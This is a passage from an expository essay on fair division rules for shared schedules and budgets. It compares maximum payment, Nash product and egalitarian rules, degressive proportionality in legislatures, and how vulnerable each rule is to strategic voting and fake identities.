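The conditional utilitarian rule is monotonic and never produces irrational shares, but merging districts can change its results too. In another example from Aziz and colleagues' 2024 paper, an outcome gets 30 per cent in each of two districts but only 25 per cent when they vote together. The rule can also protect groups badly. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, two like only sport, 49 like sport and all 49 local programmes, and the other 49 like opera and one local programme each, a different one for each person. Sport has 51 supporters, each local programme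 has 50 and opera has 49, so each opera lover gives her 1 per cent to her own local programme and opera gets nothing. The 49 opera lovers get 1 per cent each, but they could each have had 49 per cent by pooling their shares on opera.

The local programmes look popular because 49 people who have already spent their shares on sport also like them. The *maximum payment rule* corrects this by counting only people who still have money to spend. Each agent starts with 1/n of the budget. The outcome with the most supporters receives all of their shares, and the rule repeats this step with the remaining agents until everyone has paid. In the town, 51 people pay for sport. Opera then has 49 supporters with money left and each local programme has one, so opera gets 49 per cent.

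Aziz and colleagues illustrate the rule with twelve voters. Four like a and b, four like only a, two like b and c, one likes c and d, and one likes only d. Outcome a has eight supporters and gets 8/12. Three of the remaining four voters like c, which gets 3/12, and the last voter's 1/12 goes to d. Outcome b gets nothing, although half of the voters like it, because the shares of all six have already gone to a or c.

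The rule comes within a factor of 2 of average fair share, meaning that any group of s members who all like some outcome x has an average utility of at least half of s/n. While r of them still have their money, x could collect at least r/n, so the outcome the rule picks next also collects at least r/n. Any members who pay for that outcome like it, so each has a utility of at least r/n. In order of payment, the members' utilities are therefore at least s/n, (s − 1)/n and so on down to 1/n. Their average is at least (s + 1)/(2n), which is more than half of s/n.

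This rule is monotonic, and its shares are always whole multiples of 1/n, so anyone can check the result by hand. If the same outcome comes first in two districts, its share in a joint vote lies between its two district shares. Aziz and colleagues also study a variant in which voters pay in instalments. This variant approximates average fair share within a factor of 3/2, the best possible for rules of this kind, but it is not monotonic.

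The next table compares the rules' worst-case results, drawing on the 2026 paper by Aziz and colleagues. The first results column shows the factor by which one may have to multiply everyone's utility before average fair share holds. The second shows the largest factor by which another mixture could raise everyone's utility.

| Rule | Shortfall from average fair share | Room to improve everyone's utility |
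|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | unlimited | none |
| Egalitarian | grows in proportion to the number of options | none |
| Conditional utilitarian | grows in proportion to the number of agents | grows at most like the cube root of the number of agents |
| Maximum payment | at most 2 | grows like the logarithm of the number of agents |
| Nash product | none | none |

The maximum payment rule can therefore waste some of the budget, which the egalitarian rule never does. But the number of options also limits this waste. With m options, no other mixture can multiply everyone's utility by more than √m/(2 − 2/√m), which is about 2.3 for ten options. Aziz and colleagues expect severe cases to be rare in real elections.

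## How much can group size count between "not at all" and "the majority takes everything"?

The Nash product rule belongs to a large family of rules, with the utilitarian and egalitarian rules at its two ends. Each rule in the family chooses the mixture that maximises the sum of h(U(i)) over all agents, where U(i) is agent i's utility and h is an increasing, strictly concave function, so each additional unit of an agent's utility adds less to the sum than the one before. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues call these the *h-rules* and trace them to the 2005 article by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong. The Nash product rule is the case where h is the logarithm.

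### One number sets the weight of size

One branch of the family uses the power form

h(x) = x^(1−a) / (1−a),

where a is any positive number other than 1, and the logarithm fills the gap at a = 1. The slope of h is x^(−a), so a small gain for someone with a utility of 0.2 counts 2^a times as much as the same gain for someone with 0.4. That is twice as much at a = 1, 32 times at a = 5 and 1,024 times at a = 10. A thousand people at 0.4 can still outvote one person at 0.2 when a is 5, but not when a is 10.

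Suppose two groups of p and q people want different programmes and have nothing in common. If the first group gets a share x of the airtime, the rule maximises p × h(x) + q × h(1 − x). Moving a little airtime from one group to the other must bring no gain at the best mixture, so

p × x^(−a) = q × (1 − x)^(−a), which gives x / (1 − x) = (p/q)^(1/a).

The ratio of the two groups' shares equals the ratio of their sizes raised to the power 1/a, the *size exponent*. The table applies this formula to a group of 90 people against a group of 10, and then to 900 against the same 10.

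| a | Size exponent | 90 against 10 | 900 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 (utilitarian in the limit) | very large | 100% to 0 | 100% to 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 98.8% to 1.2% | 99.99% to 0.01% |
| 1 (Nash product) | 1 | 90% to 10% | 98.9% to 1.1% |
| 2 (square root) | 1/2 | 75% to 25% | 90.5% to 9.5% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 61% to 39% | 71% to 29% |
| without limit (egalitarian) | 0 | 50% to 50% | 50% to 50% |

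Only the last row is clone invariant. At a = 5 the ten people do very well against 90 opponents, but nine million opponents would take 94 per cent of the airtime.

The size exponent has the same role as the constant power that Chae and Moulin's conditions do not fix for bargaining groups. An exponent of 2 matches the proximity weights that Brams, Kilgour and Sanver use for committees.

With more than two separate camps, each camp's share is proportional to its size raised to the power 1/a. In the town where forty people agree and sixty have separate tastes, the forty get 40 per cent under the Nash product rule, 9.5 per cent at a = 2, 3.4 per cent at a = 5 and 1.6 per cent under the egalitarian rule. The exponent of one half at a = 2 may look like a mild discount between two camps, but it leaves the forty with only about a quarter of their proportional share when the opposition is scattered.

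### Why only the logarithm gives proportional shares

The Nash product rule is the only h-rule that meets unanimous fair share, the guarantee that if s of n people have identical preferences, they get at least s/n. Aziz and colleagues credit the result to an earlier working paper by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong. The proof is short if h is smooth.

Take a town whose camps have nothing in common. Unanimous fair share then requires each camp to get exactly its proportion of the population, because the proportions already add up to 1. The rule chooses these shares only if extra airtime is worth the same to every camp. For a camp with proportion x, its worth is proportional to x × h′(x), where h′ is the slope of h. So x × h′(x) must be equal for any two camps that can live in the same town. Any two proportions x and y can each share a town with the same tiny camp, of proportion z, which gives

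x × h′(x) = z × h′(z) = y × h′(y).

Therefore x × h′(x) is a constant c, so h′(x) = c/x and h is the logarithm, up to a change of scale that doesn't affect the choice.

The Nash product rule is also the only h-rule that satisfies decentralisation, the condition that a camp's utility should not depend on whether another camp agrees internally. In the earlier example with three agents who each like a different outcome, agent 1 gets a third of the schedule. If the other two come to agree, her share stays at a third under the Nash product rule, but rises to 41 per cent at a = 2 and falls to 20 per cent at a = 1/2.

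Individual fair share is easier to satisfy. According to Aziz and colleagues, an h-rule guarantees every agent at least 1/n if h is at least as concave as the logarithm, and fails to do so if h is less concave. In the power form, the dividing line is a = 1. To see why larger values pass, let U(j) be the lowest utility and compare the chosen mixture with one that gives the whole schedule to an outcome agent j likes. The comparison can't favour the alternative, and this implies

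U(j)^(−a) ≤ the sum of U(i)^(1−a) over all agents.

When a is at least 1, no term on the right is larger than U(j)^(1−a), so the sum is at most n × U(j)^(1−a). Dividing through gives U(j) ≥ 1/n. When a is below 1, individual fair share can fail, as when one dissenter faces 99 people. At a = 1/2 she gets 1/9,802 of the airtime, about nine seconds a day, while individual fair share requires 1/100, about a quarter of an hour.

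### Guerdjikova and Nehring's characterisation

The uniqueness result compares the Nash product rule only with other h-rules, so it leaves open whether a quite different procedure would do as well. Guerdjikova and Nehring answered a broader version of this question in 2014, with a theorem summarised in the 2024 paper on payment schemes by Aziz and colleagues. The theorem covers rules that take approval ballots and may return a set of mixtures, as long as the set contains every average of its members. Among these, only the rule that returns all the Nash mixtures meets five conditions: a mild form of proportionality, continuity, efficiency, independence of outcomes that get no share, and population consistency.

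Population consistency concerns two separate electorates that choose among the same outcomes. If both choose some of the same mixtures, the combined electorate must choose exactly those shared mixtures. For example, if two districts each find the same timetable best, population consistency prevents a joint vote from overturning it.

Every h-rule satisfies consistency, because a mixture that maximises each of two sums also maximises their total. The egalitarian rule does too, because if leximin ranks one mixture above another in each of two electorates, it ranks them the same way in the combined electorate. Consistency therefore can't single out the logarithm, but the proportionality condition presumably does. Consistency does exclude some procedures outside the family, such as the conditional utilitarian rule, which fails even the weakest version that Aziz and colleagues test.

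The theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier example in which an outcome lost share when two districts voted together. The districts had chosen different mixtures, so population consistency did not apply. Ruling out such cases would require a stronger condition, which the Nash product rule fails.

### What happens at the two ends

Strict participation requires that an agent always gain by voting unless she is already fully satisfied. Neither the utilitarian nor the egalitarian rule meets this condition. Aziz and colleagues show that an h-rule meets it whenever h is infinitely steep at zero. Because x^(−a) grows without limit near zero for every positive a, every rule strictly between the two ends of the power branch satisfies strict participation.

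An infinite slope at zero ensures that every camp gets something. With h(x) = log(x + 0.1), whose slope at zero is only 10, a camp gets nothing if its opponents outnumber it by 11 to 1 or more. One chess player facing 99 sport fans gets no airtime until nine more chess players join her.

The change at the egalitarian end is less abrupt than a list of properties suggests. If an eleventh person joins the ten who face 90, the group's share rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent at a = 1, and from 39.2 to 39.6 per cent at a = 5. At a = 1,000 the gain is about two seconds of airtime a day. The rule still satisfies strict participation there, but such a small gain is very unlikely to persuade anyone to vote. In general, the gain from joining a group shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/a and reaches zero at the egalitarian rule.

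### Seats for states and countries

Legislatures face a similar choice when they represent territories of very different sizes. In the US Senate, every state has two seats, a size exponent of 0. In the House of Representatives, seats are roughly proportional to population, an exponent of 1. California has nearly 70 times as many people as Wyoming, and 52 House seats to Wyoming's one. In the Electoral College, each state has as many electors as it has seats in both chambers, so California has 54 electors to Wyoming's three, or 18 times as many.

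The European Parliament aims for something in between, which European treaties call *degressive proportionality*. The treaties used the term for years without defining it, and the Parliament defined it in a resolution of October 2007. A member from a more populous country must represent more citizens than a member from a less populous one, but a less populous country must never have more seats. Seats come in whole numbers, so no parliament can meet the definition exactly, and in practice it applies to the seat numbers before rounding.

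Seats proportional to population raised to the power 1/a fit this definition when a is at least 1, which is also the range where the power branch guarantees individual fair share. If a were below 1, bigger countries would have more seats per citizen. Germany has roughly 150 times the population of Malta and 16 times as many seats (96 against 6). Setting 1/a to about 0.55 would produce that ratio, although the Parliament's seats come from negotiation rather than a formula.

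### The square-root law

A classic argument for an exponent of one half comes from Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, who proposed in 1946 that a country's weight in an international assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population. The argument assumes that each country casts a single bloc vote, decided by its own majority, and that every citizen's opinion is an independent coin toss. A citizen's vote then matters only if the others tie. The chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,250 among a million voters and 1 in 2,500 among four million. Quadrupling the population therefore halves each citizen's influence at home, so the larger country needs twice the weight in the assembly to give all citizens equal influence.

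Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues point out in *Optimal Apportionment* (2012, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013) that the weak point is the coin-toss assumption, which treats citizens' opinions as independent. The weights that maximise the number of citizens who get their way depend on the typical margin between the two sides within each country. If opinions are independent, that margin is around 1,000 in a country of a million and 2,000 in a country of four million, so it grows with the square root of the population. If any two compatriots' opinions have a correlation of just 0.0001, the margins become about 10,000 and 40,000, so both the margins and the best weights grow in proportion to the population. Koriyama and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Gelman, Katz and Bafumi that rejected independence on empirical grounds.

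In 1971 the economist Henri Theil also derived the square root, using an argument that doesn't depend on coin tosses. If a citizen's request is granted with a probability equal to her country's weight w, she needs on average 1/w attempts for each success. Theil chose the weights that minimise the average of 1/w over all citizens. This is the same as maximising the average of −1/w, which is the power form with a = 2. For a television channel, the rule with a = 2 likewise minimises the average time that viewers wait for a programme they like, if programmes come up at random.

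### The argument from concave utility

Koriyama and colleagues defend degressive proportionality without fixing an exponent. In their model, countries take many yes-or-no decisions by weighted majority. Each citizen's utility is ψ(p), where p is how often the decisions go her way and ψ is increasing and concave. The objective is to maximise the total utility of all citizens.

Suppose one country has 60 million people and four others have 10 million each. Everyone within a country agrees, and each country is equally likely to want a yes or a no, independently of the others. With weights proportional to population, the large country decides everything, and citizens of the small countries get their way only when they happen to agree with it, which is half the time. If the large country has only three times the weight of a small one, it loses when all four others oppose it, which happens in one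 of 16 decisions on average.

| Weights | Large country gets its way | Small countries get their way | Average over all citizens | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 50% | 80% | 75.8% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 93.8% | 56.3% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| equal | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |

If ψ is linear, only the ordinary average matters, and proportional weights are best. If ψ is the logarithm, the geometric average matters, and the middle row is best. If only the worst-off citizen counts, equal weights are best. Koriyama and colleagues prove that, in general, the best weight for a country is proportional to its population times the slope of ψ at its citizens' success rate. Citizens of large countries succeed more often, so ψ is flatter at their success rate, and an extra victory is worth less to them.

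The December 2012 draft takes ψ(u) = u^α, with α between 0 and 1, and mistakenly gives the maximin criterion as the limit when α tends to 0. That limit is the logarithm, which lies in the middle of the range. Maximin requires α to tend to minus infinity, which corresponds to a growing without limit in the power form.

The argument depends on whether each extra victory is worth less than the one before. Koriyama and colleagues derive this diminishing value from individual preferences. If each decision is worth a dollar and people value their thousandth dollar less than their first, ψ is concave. A referee suggested a counterexample, a series of military sanctions that work only if the group adopts several of them, so supporters value the later votes more than the first. Koriyama and colleagues respond by bundling such linked decisions into one theme and assuming diminishing returns across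 themes. This is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on how one groups decisions into themes.

### Groups on a map and groups of the like-minded

All these institutions fix their groups in advance, by territory. The egalitarian rule has no list of groups, and agents count as one only if their preferences are identical. The two approaches can give very different results. For example, a broadcaster might serve fifty states, where everyone in 49 states likes only sport and everyone in the fiftieth likes only music. If each state controls an equal share of the airtime, music gets 2 per cent. Under the egalitarian rule it gets half, because the 49 states are duplicates of each other.

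Now suppose that in every state nine people in ten like sport and one in ten likes music, and that each state's majority decides how to use the state's share. Music then gets nothing, whereas the egalitarian rule again gives it half. Equal representation of states protects a minority only if its members are concentrated in particular states.

The distinction also limits the case for degressive weights. Koriyama and colleagues assume that countries' opinions are independent, and they warn that their result would not hold if those opinions were correlated. If some countries always agree, the model treats them as a single country with their combined population. Suppose three countries of 10 million always vote alike, and a fourth of 12 million doesn't follow them. The best weights treat the three as one country of 30 million, so they get less weight per citizen than the country of 12 million.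 This is the reverse of degressive proportionality, which gives smaller countries more weight per citizen.

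## Can a rule that ignores duplicates be exploited?

The egalitarian rule can be exploited because it merges only agents whose ballots are identical, so people who want the same thing can gain by casting different ballots. A single voter, a group of friends and a person with several accounts can all do this, but a remedy that stops the first two does not stop the third.

### Hiding a shared taste

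A rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can gain by misreporting her preferences. Aziz and colleagues show in *Fair mixing* that the egalitarian rule is not strategyproof, even with only three agents. The first likes a and b, the second likes only b, and the third likes only c. If all three are honest, the rule gives b and c half each, and everyone has a utility of 1/2. Outcome a gets nothing because only the first agent likes a, while both the first and second like b.

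Now suppose the first agent reports that she likes only a. No two ballots now share an outcome, so each outcome gets a third. She still enjoys b, so her true utility is 2/3. The other two agents' utilities drop from 1/2 to 1/3.

| First agent's ballot | a | b | c | Her true utility | Her utility if barred from what she didn't tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b (honest) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
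| only a | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The lie works because the second agent already claims b. The first agent hides that she likes b too, so she still benefits from the second agent's claim and adds a claim of her own.

Clone invariance makes the problem worse because the lie works equally well in a large group. If a million people like only b and another million like only c, the first agent's false ballot still moves a third of the schedule to a. Under the Nash product rule, she would gain nothing by lying. In a group of three, that rule gives b 2/3 of the schedule if she is honest, and gives a and b together 2/3 if she lies.

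### Barring people from what they claim to dislike

In some decisions the organiser can exclude people from outcomes they didn't claim to like. A club can turn members away from meetings they said they couldn't attend, and a cable channel can block programmes a subscriber claimed to dislike, but an over-the-air channel can't. With exclusion, the liar in the example can consume only a, so her utility is 1/3 rather than 2/3.

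Let L be the list of outcomes an agent likes, and let L′ be the list she reports. A rule is *excludable strategyproof* if her utility from reporting L is always at least the total share that the rule would give to outcomes on both lists if she reported L′. Aziz and colleagues prove that the egalitarian rule has this property by following its rounds one by one. A shorter proof uses max-min fairness, the condition that any alternative that raises one agent's utility must lower the utility of another agent whose utility was no higher.

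Suppose a lie did benefit the liar despite the exclusion, and let t be her utility when she is honest. When she lies, she gets more than t from outcomes on both lists, so her true utility and the utility the rule calculates from her false ballot both exceed t. Call the two results the honest mixture and the false mixture. Each is max-min fair for the ballots that produced it.

The false mixture raises the liar above t, so it must lower another agent who had at most t. Consider all the other agents whose utilities differ between the two mixtures. Let m be the lowest utility that either mixture gives to any of them, and let k be an agent who gets m. Then m is below t.

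- If k gets m from the honest mixture, the false mixture raises her, so it must lower someone who had at most m. This can't be the liar, who gains. Another agent must therefore end up below m.
- If k gets m from the false mixture, the honest mixture raises her. It must then lower someone whose calculated utility under the false mixture was at most m. This can't be the liar either, because her calculated utility was above t. Again another agent must end up below m.

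Both cases contradict the choice of m as the lowest, so the lie can't pay.

Without exclusion, the proof fails at the second step because a liar's calculated utility may be below t while her true utility is above it. In the example, t is 1/2, her calculated utility is 1/3 and her true utility is 2/3. The proof also shows that an agent must hide an outcome she likes to gain from lying. Ticking extra outcomes she dislikes never helps her, even without exclusion, because her calculated utility is then at least as high as her true utility.

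The Nash product rule has the opposite weakness. It fails even the excludable test, because agents can gain by claiming to like outcomes they don't. In one of Aziz and colleagues' examples, 860 agents choose among four outcomes, and 45 of them like only a. If 44 of the 45 also claim to like b, the share of a rises from 45 to 50 per cent. Exclusion doesn't deter them, because they still have access to a and don't mind being let into b. A single voter's gain can be tiny. In an example with 36 agents, one supporter of a who also claims to like b raises the share of a from 41.6 to 41.8 per cent.

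### How much one liar can gain

Most decisions don't allow exclusion, so the size of the possible gain from lying matters. The *incentive ratio* of a rule is the largest factor by which lying can increase any voter's utility in any situation. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. In their 2026 paper on budget division, Aziz and colleagues show that the egalitarian rule's ratio lies between (m − 2)/2 and m, where m is the number of options.

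The upper limit is immediate, because the egalitarian rule never gives anyone less than 1/m and nobody's utility can exceed 1.

An example for the lower limit has sixteen viewers in a four-by-four grid and ten programmes. Each row has one programme that all four of its viewers like, and so does each of the first three columns. The fourth column has three programmes, and each of its viewers likes two of them, so that every pair is liked by at least one viewer. To give everybody a utility of t, the channel can use the row programmes, which take 4t of the airtime, or the column programmes, which take 4.5t (3t for the first three columns and 1.5t for the fourth). The row programmes take less airtime, so each of them gets a quarter of the total.

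Suppose the viewer in the top left corner likes her row's programme and all six column programmes. If she reports this honestly, her utility is 1/4. If she claims to like only the first column's programme, serving everyone by rows would take 5t. Serving everyone by columns still takes 4.5t, so the rule switches to columns. All the airtime then goes to programmes she likes, and her utility rises to 1. In a grid with k rows and k columns, which has 2k + 2 programmes, the same lie multiplies her utility by k.

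Under the Nash product rule, the ratio is 2 for any number of voters and options. The proof builds on the inequality behind that rule's fairness guarantees. If we divide each voter's utility under any other mixture by her utility under the honest Nash mixture, the n quotients add up to at most n. So if a liar more than doubled her utility, the quotients of the other n − 1 voters would add up to less than n − 2.

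But whatever one voter reports, the product of the others' utilities stays above 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the highest product they could reach without her. The product of their ratios is therefore at least 1/e, so the ratios sum to at least (n − 1) × e^(−1/(n − 1)). This is more than n − 2, so the lie is impossible.

The bound also holds when voters report finer preferences than likes and dislikes, as long as their utilities are concave. It extends to groups, so no group can more than double every member's utility by lying.

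The bound gives the worst case, and an example with twenty viewers shows what an actual lie can gain. Nine like only sport, eight like jazz, folk and opera, and three like sport and one kind of music, different for each of them. The Nash product rule gives sport about 57 per cent of the day and each kind of music about 14, so the viewer who likes sport and jazz enjoys 71 per cent of the day. If she ticks only jazz, sport gets 55 per cent and jazz 45, so she enjoys the whole day, 1.4 times as much as before.

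A rule can get its ratio below 2 only by giving up other properties. Aziz and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least 2 for every rule that meets average fair share, and for every rule that maximises a sum of strictly concave functions of the agents' utilities. The second group includes the whole power family between the utilitarian and egalitarian ends, even rules very close to the utilitarian rule, which is itself strategyproof. The ratio is also at least 2 for efficient rules that meet group fair share and a few basic conditions, such as treating all voters and all options alike. Blending the Nash mixture with an equal split among all options can bring the ratio below 2, but a notable reduction requires a blend that is almost entirely the equal split, so the votes hardly affect the outcome.

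### What simulations found

Worst cases can be rare, so Aziz and colleagues also ran experiments with 10 options and between 10 and 100 voters. They generated ballots in three ways. In the first, each voter approves each option with 30 per cent probability. In the second, voters and options are random points in a ball, and voters approve the options near them. In the third, voters have noisy copies of one common ranking and approve their top few options. For each set of ballots, a program tried every possible lie by every voter and recorded the largest gain.

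The table gives the average of these largest gains for 100 voters. It includes the *fair utilitarian rule*, an efficient rule in which each voter controls an equal share. Voters who support the most popular outcomes have their shares assigned to those outcomes first. The rule then increases the weight of the remaining voters until another outcome ties with them in weighted support, and assigns the shares of its remaining supporters next.

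| Rule | Random approvals | Points in a ball | Common ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Fair utilitarian | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Egalitarian | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| Maximum payment | 2.52 | 1.79 | 1.29 |

Somebody could gain by lying in at least 97 per cent of the cases under the egalitarian rule and in all of them under the Nash product rule, so the difference is in how much they could gain. In the simulations, lying multiplied a voter's utility by at most 3.61 under the egalitarian rule and 1.64 under the Nash product rule. Under the maximum payment rule, one voter multiplied her utility by 37. The worst case grows with the number of voters under both the maximum payment rule and the fair utilitarian rule.

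These figures assume a liar who knows everyone else's ballot and tests about a thousand alternatives, so they overstate what ordinary voters would achieve. However, a helpful lie under the egalitarian rule is often easy to find. According to Aziz and colleagues, a voter can usually gain by ticking only those of her favourites that would otherwise get nothing. She needs only a rough idea of which options will do well without her.

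In a very large and varied group, every option may have at least one supporter who likes nothing else. The egalitarian rule then splits the schedule equally among all the options, and Aziz and colleagues note that nobody can manipulate it. They expect this to happen under all three of their models once there are enough voters. Lying doesn't help in that case because ballots have almost no influence on the result.

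### Friends who split their ballots

Two friends both like a1 and a2, and a third person likes only b. If everyone votes honestly, the egalitarian rule gives b half of the schedule and the friends' outcomes the other half. Neither friend can gain by lying alone. If one ticks only a1, the other still accepts a1, so the split stays the same. But if one ticks only a1 and the other only a2, each of the three outcomes gets a third of the schedule, and both friends get an outcome they like 2/3 of the time.

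The friends need two outcomes that they both like, which can be the same thing under two names. Listing sport as ten separate sports has no effect while the fans tick all ten, but it lets them split. In the town with 59 sport fans, 40 music fans and one chess player, honest ballots give each camp a third of the airtime. If the sport fans divide into ten groups, one for each sport, there are twelve separate claims and sport gets ten of them, or 83 per cent of the airtime, compared with the 59 per cent that would be proportional to their numbers. If the music fans then split among five genres, the shares become 10/16 for sport, 5/16 for music and 1/16 for chess.

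The result therefore depends on how finely the channel divides its list, which gives considerable power to whoever writes it. If every camp had at least as many programmes as members, and each member claimed a different one, the 100 claims would give sport 59 per cent, music 40 and chess 1. So if everyone lied in this coordinated way, the egalitarian rule would produce the proportional shares that it does not produce when voters are honest. Under the Nash product rule, the sports fans gain nothing by splitting, since they get 59 per cent either way.

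Exclusion protects against this too. If the channel admits each fan only to the one sport she ticked, she gets 1/12 instead of 1/3. With exclusion, no group can lie so that every member gains. The earlier proof still works if t is the lowest utility any member gets when the group is honest, because if every member gained by lying, all their true and calculated utilities would be above t.

Exclusion doesn't stop a member from lying to help someone else, though. Suppose that Ann, who can come to her club on Monday or Tuesday, says that she can come only on Mondays. The schedule then changes as it did when Eve joined, and the Tuesday meetings move to Monday. Ann still attends half of the meetings, so she loses nothing by lying, even if the club holds her to it. Carl's share rises from 3/4 of the meetings to all of them, while Dana's falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Carl could reward Ann for the lie.

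### One person with several identities

In an online poll, one person may be able to vote under several names. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can ever gain by casting extra ballots. Clone invariance alone does not guarantee this. It makes a thousand copies of a ballot count as much as one, but extra ballots that differ from each other still count separately.

Suppose 99 residents like only music, and one likes ten sports and nothing else. The table compares what she can achieve with ten accounts.

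| Ballots she casts | Her utility, egalitarian rule | Her utility, Nash product rule |
|---|---|---|
| One, ticking all ten sports | 50% | 1% |
| Ten identical ones | 50% | 9.2% |
| Ten, each ticking a different sport | 90.9% | 9.2% |

The egalitarian rule is immune to ballot stuffing with identical ballots but very vulnerable to fake accounts that report different preferences. Excluding accounts from sports does not prevent this, because each account admits its holder to one sport and one person holds all ten accounts.

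With only two outcomes, *a* and *b*, the egalitarian rule can't be exploited by inventing voters. If some voters accept only *a* and others accept only *b*, each outcome gets half. If nobody accepts only *b*, *a* gets everything. If a supporter of *a* invents more supporters of *a*, nothing changes, and inventing supporters of *b* can only hurt her.

The same rule, run as a lottery, appears in work on voters who rank the alternatives and may have several identities. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), Conitzer calls a rule anonymity-proof if it is false-name-proof and nobody gains by not voting. Every anonymity-proof rule that treats all alternatives alike ignores the ballots with some fixed probability and picks an alternative at random. Otherwise it draws two alternatives at random, chooses the one that every voter prefers if they all agree, and tosses a fair coin if they don't.

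This kind of safety leaves much of the outcome to chance. One voter who disagrees with a million others turns a certain result into a coin toss. Even an alternative that everyone ranks first wins only if the draw includes it, which has a probability of 2/m with m alternatives, or one in five with ten.

Protection from fake identities conflicts with respect for numbers. Suppose a rule disregards names, and a newcomer with exactly Ann's preferences joins the group. If nobody ever gains by staying away, the newcomer is at least as well off as if she had not joined. If the rule is false-name-proof, Ann is no better off than before, because she could have cast the newcomer's ballot herself. The two have the same utility, so the newcomer's arrival neither helps nor harms either of them. Any rule that disregards names and satisfies strict participation, under which each extra supporter improves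 her side's result, therefore rewards fake supporters as well.

The conflict is weaker if extra identities cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that earlier results assumed extra votes were free. They find that when votes have a cost, a rule can resist fake identities and still pick the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows. However, if coalitions can share the cost of extra votes, the best rule that resists them has a relatively low probability of picking the majority's choice, even in a large electorate. An organiser who can make identities costly, or check them, can therefore let the number of supporters influence the outcome.

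### Why every fair and efficient rule rewards some lies

A rule that ignores duplicates can reward individual lies, as many other rules do. In the like-or-dislike model, no rule can be efficient and strategyproof and also give every agent a positive share. In 2005 Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved the weaker result that no efficient, strategyproof rule can treat all agents and all outcomes alike and guarantee everyone a share of at least 1/n. Their proof needed at least five agents and seventeen outcomes. They conjectured that the stronger statement was also true.

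The conjecture stood until 2021, when Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, proved it for at least six agents and four outcomes, without assuming that the rule treats everybody alike. With that assumption, five agents and four outcomes are enough. (Moulin's 2024 slides give five of each, which matches neither version.)

The version with equal treatment has a proof short enough to check by hand, which Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) presented in a talk of the same title. Take five agents with these preferences:

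- Agent 1 likes only a.
- Agent 2 likes a and c.
- Agent 3 likes a and d.
- Agent 4 likes b and c.
- Agent 5 likes a and b.

Swapping b and c swaps agents 2 and 5 and changes nothing else. A rule that treats all agents alike and all outcomes alike must therefore give b and c equal shares. Agent 4 likes only these two, so both shares are positive. Agent 5 dislikes c, so her utility is below 1.

Now suppose agent 5 claims to like b and d instead. In the new list, c and d can trade places, so they get equal shares. If those shares were positive, moving c's share to a and d's share to b would benefit agent 1 and leave agents 2 to 5 with the same utility, judged by their ballots. An efficient rule must therefore give c and d nothing. Everything goes to a and b, both of which agent 5 really likes, so her utility rises to 1.

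Proving the result without assuming equal treatment took a computer. Efficiency and positive share depend only on which outcomes get something, not on how much they get. Brandl and colleagues therefore weakened strategyproofness to depend only on this too, for example by counting a lie as successful only if it raises the liar to full utility. This let them write the question as a long list of yes-or-no conditions and use a program called a SAT solver to test it for contradictions. The resulting proof covers 386 sets of ballots, moving between them by changing one ballot at a time. Because the condition is weaker, the theorem also excludes rules that let voters gain a little by lying, as long as no lie raises a voter to full utility.

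The numbers of agents and outcomes in the version with equal treatment cannot be reduced. An outcome is undominated if no other outcome pleases all the same people and at least one more. Aziz and colleagues note that with at most four agents or at most three outcomes, any mixture of undominated outcomes is efficient. The conditional utilitarian rule uses only undominated outcomes, so in these cases it is efficient as well as strategyproof and fair.

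### A combination nobody has found

Exclusion lets the egalitarian rule avoid the theorem, but the rule ignores how many agents share the same preferences. Ideally, a rule would be efficient and excludable strategyproof and also meet unanimous fair share, which guarantees a bloc of s identical agents at least s/n. Aziz and colleagues asked in *Fair mixing* whether such a rule exists, and whether one exists with strict participation in place of unanimous fair share. Moulin still listed both questions as open in June 2024. None of the six rules that Aziz and colleagues compare in their May 2026 paper combines efficiency and excludable strategyproofness with group fair share.

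The utilitarian and egalitarian rules are both excludable strategyproof, but Aziz and colleagues report that none of the h-rules between them is.

Brandl and colleagues did not know whether an efficient rule with group fair share could resist even padded ballots alone, in which agents add outcomes they dislike but do not hide ones they like. The impossibility remains for rules that need only resist hiding, if they treat all agents alike and all outcomes alike.

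## When is it right to ignore how many people share a preference?

The case for ignoring how many people share a preference is strongest when a group owes something to each member individually. In the 2017 preprint of *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues accept the egalitarian rule for a club that must offer important training to its members, but they write that "numbers should definitely matter" in city budgets and broadcasting.

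### A club that must train its members

A club member who needs training needs it just as much whether she is the only one free on Tuesdays or one of thirty. The club's duty is to her, and the club has met it once she finishes the course. A city budget has no such endpoint. Residents paid for it together, more money for a popular project usually benefits more people, and each resident can reasonably ask for an equal say in dividing it.

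Suppose a climbing club meets one evening a week, and members must attend 12 sessions before they may climb alone. Thirty members are free only on Mondays and one only on Tuesdays. The egalitarian rule gives each evening 26 of the year's 52 meetings, so everybody qualifies. But the club could reserve 12 meetings for each evening and divide the other 28 in proportion to how many members are free on each. Everybody would still qualify, with 39 Monday meetings and 13 Tuesday meetings. The duty to train everyone therefore justifies a guaranteed minimum, but not equal shares beyond it.

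An equal split can even leave every group short of the minimum training. If the members fall into five groups, each free on a different evening, the egalitarian rule gives each group about ten meetings, too few for anyone to qualify. The club could instead train four groups in 48 weeks and leave one out. If an egalitarian lottery picks the group to leave out, each group has a four-in-five chance of being trained, whether it has thirty members or one. Philosophers have debated this kind of choice since the 1960s, using an example with higher stakes.

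### Taurek's coin toss

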